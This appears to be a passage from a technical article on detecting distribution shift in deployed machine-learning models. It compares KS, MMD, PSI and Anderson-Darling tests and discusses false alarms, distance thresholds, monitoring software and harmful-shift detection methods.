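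Larger batches gave the clearest improvement in the study, eliminating PSI's false alarms without any correction. MMD had few false alarms but never detected the change in age, so a low alarm count is not enough to show that a detector is good.

### Alarms on real data

Random batches from one dataset lack the changes over time that weekends, holidays and software updates cause in real data. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* shows that such changes can cause false alarms. The study divided a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol into 50 consecutive windows and changed a constructed label column in some of the later ones. Bonferroni-corrected KS tests on 11 columns raised an alarm in every window, including the unaltered ones.

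Two columns of identification numbers triggered the false alarms. Their distributions differed from the reference by about 0.20 in every window, roughly nine times the corrected threshold, while the altered labels produced a gap of only 0.06. The researchers had compared the first rows of each window with the first rows of the reference table instead of drawing both at random. They did not test whether this sampling or the identification numbers themselves caused the larger gap. A stricter significance level would not have prevented the alarms, because the gap was real and large.

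A faster approximation of MMD did much better with a threshold set from 29 windows before the change. It flagged 80 per cent of the windows with strong changes and about 3 per cent of the unaltered ones. It detected none of the weak changes, which affected less than 0.6 per cent of labels. One of the unaltered windows stood out on every test, and the researchers traced the difference to natural variation in daily traffic. They count an alarm on that window as false because they had not altered it, although its data did differ.

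### Distance as a measure of size

With large windows, the KS test also rejects trivial differences. Suppose a harmless shift gives a KS distance $D$ of 0.03 from a much larger reference set. The approximate p-value, $2e^{-2nD^2}$, is 0.33 with 1,000 values, 0.055 with 2,000 and 0.00000003 with 10,000. A service whose traffic grows tenfold could start raising alarms about a difference that was already there.

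Ayers, Ramanan and Khan (2025), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing*, dealt with this by testing small subsets. They recorded the activations of three networks trained on MNIST and divided the 10,000 values of each unit into 20 groups of 500. They compared each group with a group of validation values in a 30-bin histogram, and counted a unit as passing if it passed more than half of its 20 tests. When they inverted the images, fewer than 1 per cent of units passed. When they added noise, the pass rate fell along with the networks' accuracy.

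Only 60 to 77 per cent of units passed on ordinary test images. Many of the failures probably come from the test's formula, which treats the validation histogram as exact even though it too comes from only 500 values. When there is no drift, this roughly doubles the statistic, so a test at the 1 per cent level would reject a unit whose values fill all 30 bins about two thirds of the time.

A monitor can instead report the distance itself. A KS distance of 0.03 means that the share of values below some point has changed by 3 percentage points, whatever the sample size. The measured distance contains sampling noise, so it needs a margin of error. With 95 per cent confidence, the true distance is within $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ of the measured one, again assuming a large reference set. For 10,000 values and a measured distance of 0.03, that range is about 0.016 to 0.044. Ba, whose theory covers data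 in categories, recommends reporting the p-value with the size of the shift, a confidence interval and a breakdown by category.

Some monitoring software limits the influence of sample size. For numerical data, Evidently AI uses KS p-values by default with up to 1,000 reference observations, and distance measures with a threshold of 0.1 above that. The *Distribution Shift* page in the documentation for DataEval, a software library for checking datasets, describes a detector that treats batches of more than 75 items as having 75 when it calculates the p-value. This prevents it from flagging average shifts much smaller than 0.2 standard deviations.

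A fixed distance threshold can still cause false alarms in small windows, as it did with PSI. An alarm set at a KS distance of 0.1 would flag 27 per cent of unchanged windows of 100 values, but almost no unchanged windows of 1,000.

### From distance to performance

The distance alone does not show whether a shift matters. Tonguz and Taschin tried to relate the distance to the effect of a shift on a neural network that controls traffic lights in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025). In a simulation of an intersection in Orem, Utah, they used reinforcement learning to train the network to let as many vehicles through as possible, using traffic recorded between 7 and 8 one morning. They described an hour of traffic by the share of vehicles in each of eight phases, which are groups of movements that get a green light together.

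The first experiment tested the network on real traffic from four hours of the same day. Throughput is the share of scheduled vehicles that got through the intersection.

| Hour | Distance from training traffic | Throughput | Travel time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am | 0 | 0.98 | 74 |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 0.89 | 221 |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 0.70 | 315 |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 0.66 | 635 |

The number of vehicles also varied between these hours. In the last two rows, travel time doubles while the distance hardly changes, so much of the delay may come from heavier traffic. The second experiment therefore varied the two factors separately, first the phase shares and then the number of vehicles. Throughput fell as the distance grew, even with the same number of vehicles.

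The third experiment combined seven sets of phase shares with 13 traffic volumes. On average, increasing the distance by 0.02 reduced throughput by 3.7 per cent and lengthened travel time by 42 per cent. Adding 500 vehicles an hour reduced throughput by 4.3 per cent and lengthened travel time by 76 per cent. Tonguz and Taschin suggest that a transport department could stop using the network at a distance of 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles.

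These figures do not transfer to classifiers, because the experiments measured traffic flow at one intersection rather than accuracy. Tonguz and Taschin also did not train a second network on the altered traffic, so some of the delay could come from traffic patterns that are harder for any controller. Their formula takes the largest difference between the shares of individual phases, whereas the usual KS distance compares cumulative shares. If four neighbouring phases each gain 0.02 and the other four each lose 0.02, their formula gives 0.02, but the KS distance can be 0.08. A threshold for another system would have to come from measurements of that system's performance under known shifts.

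### Anderson-Darling in monitoring software

DataEval compares a new batch with reference data one feature at a time, using one of five tests. KS is the default, and setting the method to "anderson" selects AD. The usual settings are a 5 per cent significance level with a Bonferroni correction across features. DataEval can also divide data into consecutive chunks and set alarm limits from the variation among reference chunks, which suits long-term monitoring better than a published threshold.

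The documentation recommends AD for shifts in the tails, such as rare object classes, night-time images, fog and snow. It also warns that the test can be "hyper-sensitive" and produce many alerts about changes in the tails that do not affect the model. A properly calibrated AD test gives no more false alarms on unchanged data than KS does. The warning is about real but harmless changes, so a stricter significance level would only partly solve the problem.

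DataEval cites no experiment for this advice, and its page on distribution shift references no study of AD. The advice follows from the weight in AD's formula. Simulations such as Guchenko's support the part about heavy tails, but they do not show that fog or a rare object ends up in the tails of a network's features. Fog might instead move most values of a feature slightly, or change only the correlations between features, which AD would miss. An easy way to check whether AD suits a particular network is to run it on features from known foggy images and compare the result with KS.

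### Missed shifts

False alarms are fairly easy to measure. An operator can replay held-out in-distribution data through the monitor in windows of the normal size and count the alarms. Even without such data, the total number of alarms is an upper limit, so a monitor that raised 2 alarms in 100 windows raised at most 2 false ones. But it could have missed anywhere from 0 to 98 shifts, because nobody knows which of the windows without an alarm contained one. Investigating both alarms would show which were false, but not how many shifts the monitor missed.

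Real data streams also lack records of when their distributions changed, and nearly all publications simply assume that changes occurred, according to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020). *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that synthetic streams let researchers measure errors and delays directly, but that their changes may be unrealistically simple.

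*AEGIS*, a study of monitoring for medical AI, compared batches of patients from the reference hospital with batches from another hospital, so the source of each batch determined whether an alarm was correct. Its score used Bonferroni-corrected KS tests on 34 features. The AUROC rose from 0.82 with batches of 25 patients to 1.00 with batches of 100, but at the preset threshold the monitor needed batches of 500 to catch every one from the other hospital. It raised no false alarms in 100 batches from the reference hospital at each size, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. These results cover one difference between two hospitals, not the gradual changes that might occur within either.

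If correct answers become available after the network makes its predictions, a monitor can track errors directly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) presents a test that limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often the operator checks the result. The test is designed to raise an alarm only when a chosen measure of error has become too high, so harmless shifts should not trigger it. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a method with the same aim that does not need correct answers.

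*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also uses the average error since monitoring began. This average reacts slowly to a change after a long period of stable performance. If a model's error rate is 5 per cent for 300 days and 10 per cent from then on, the running average takes another 75 days to reach 6 per cent.
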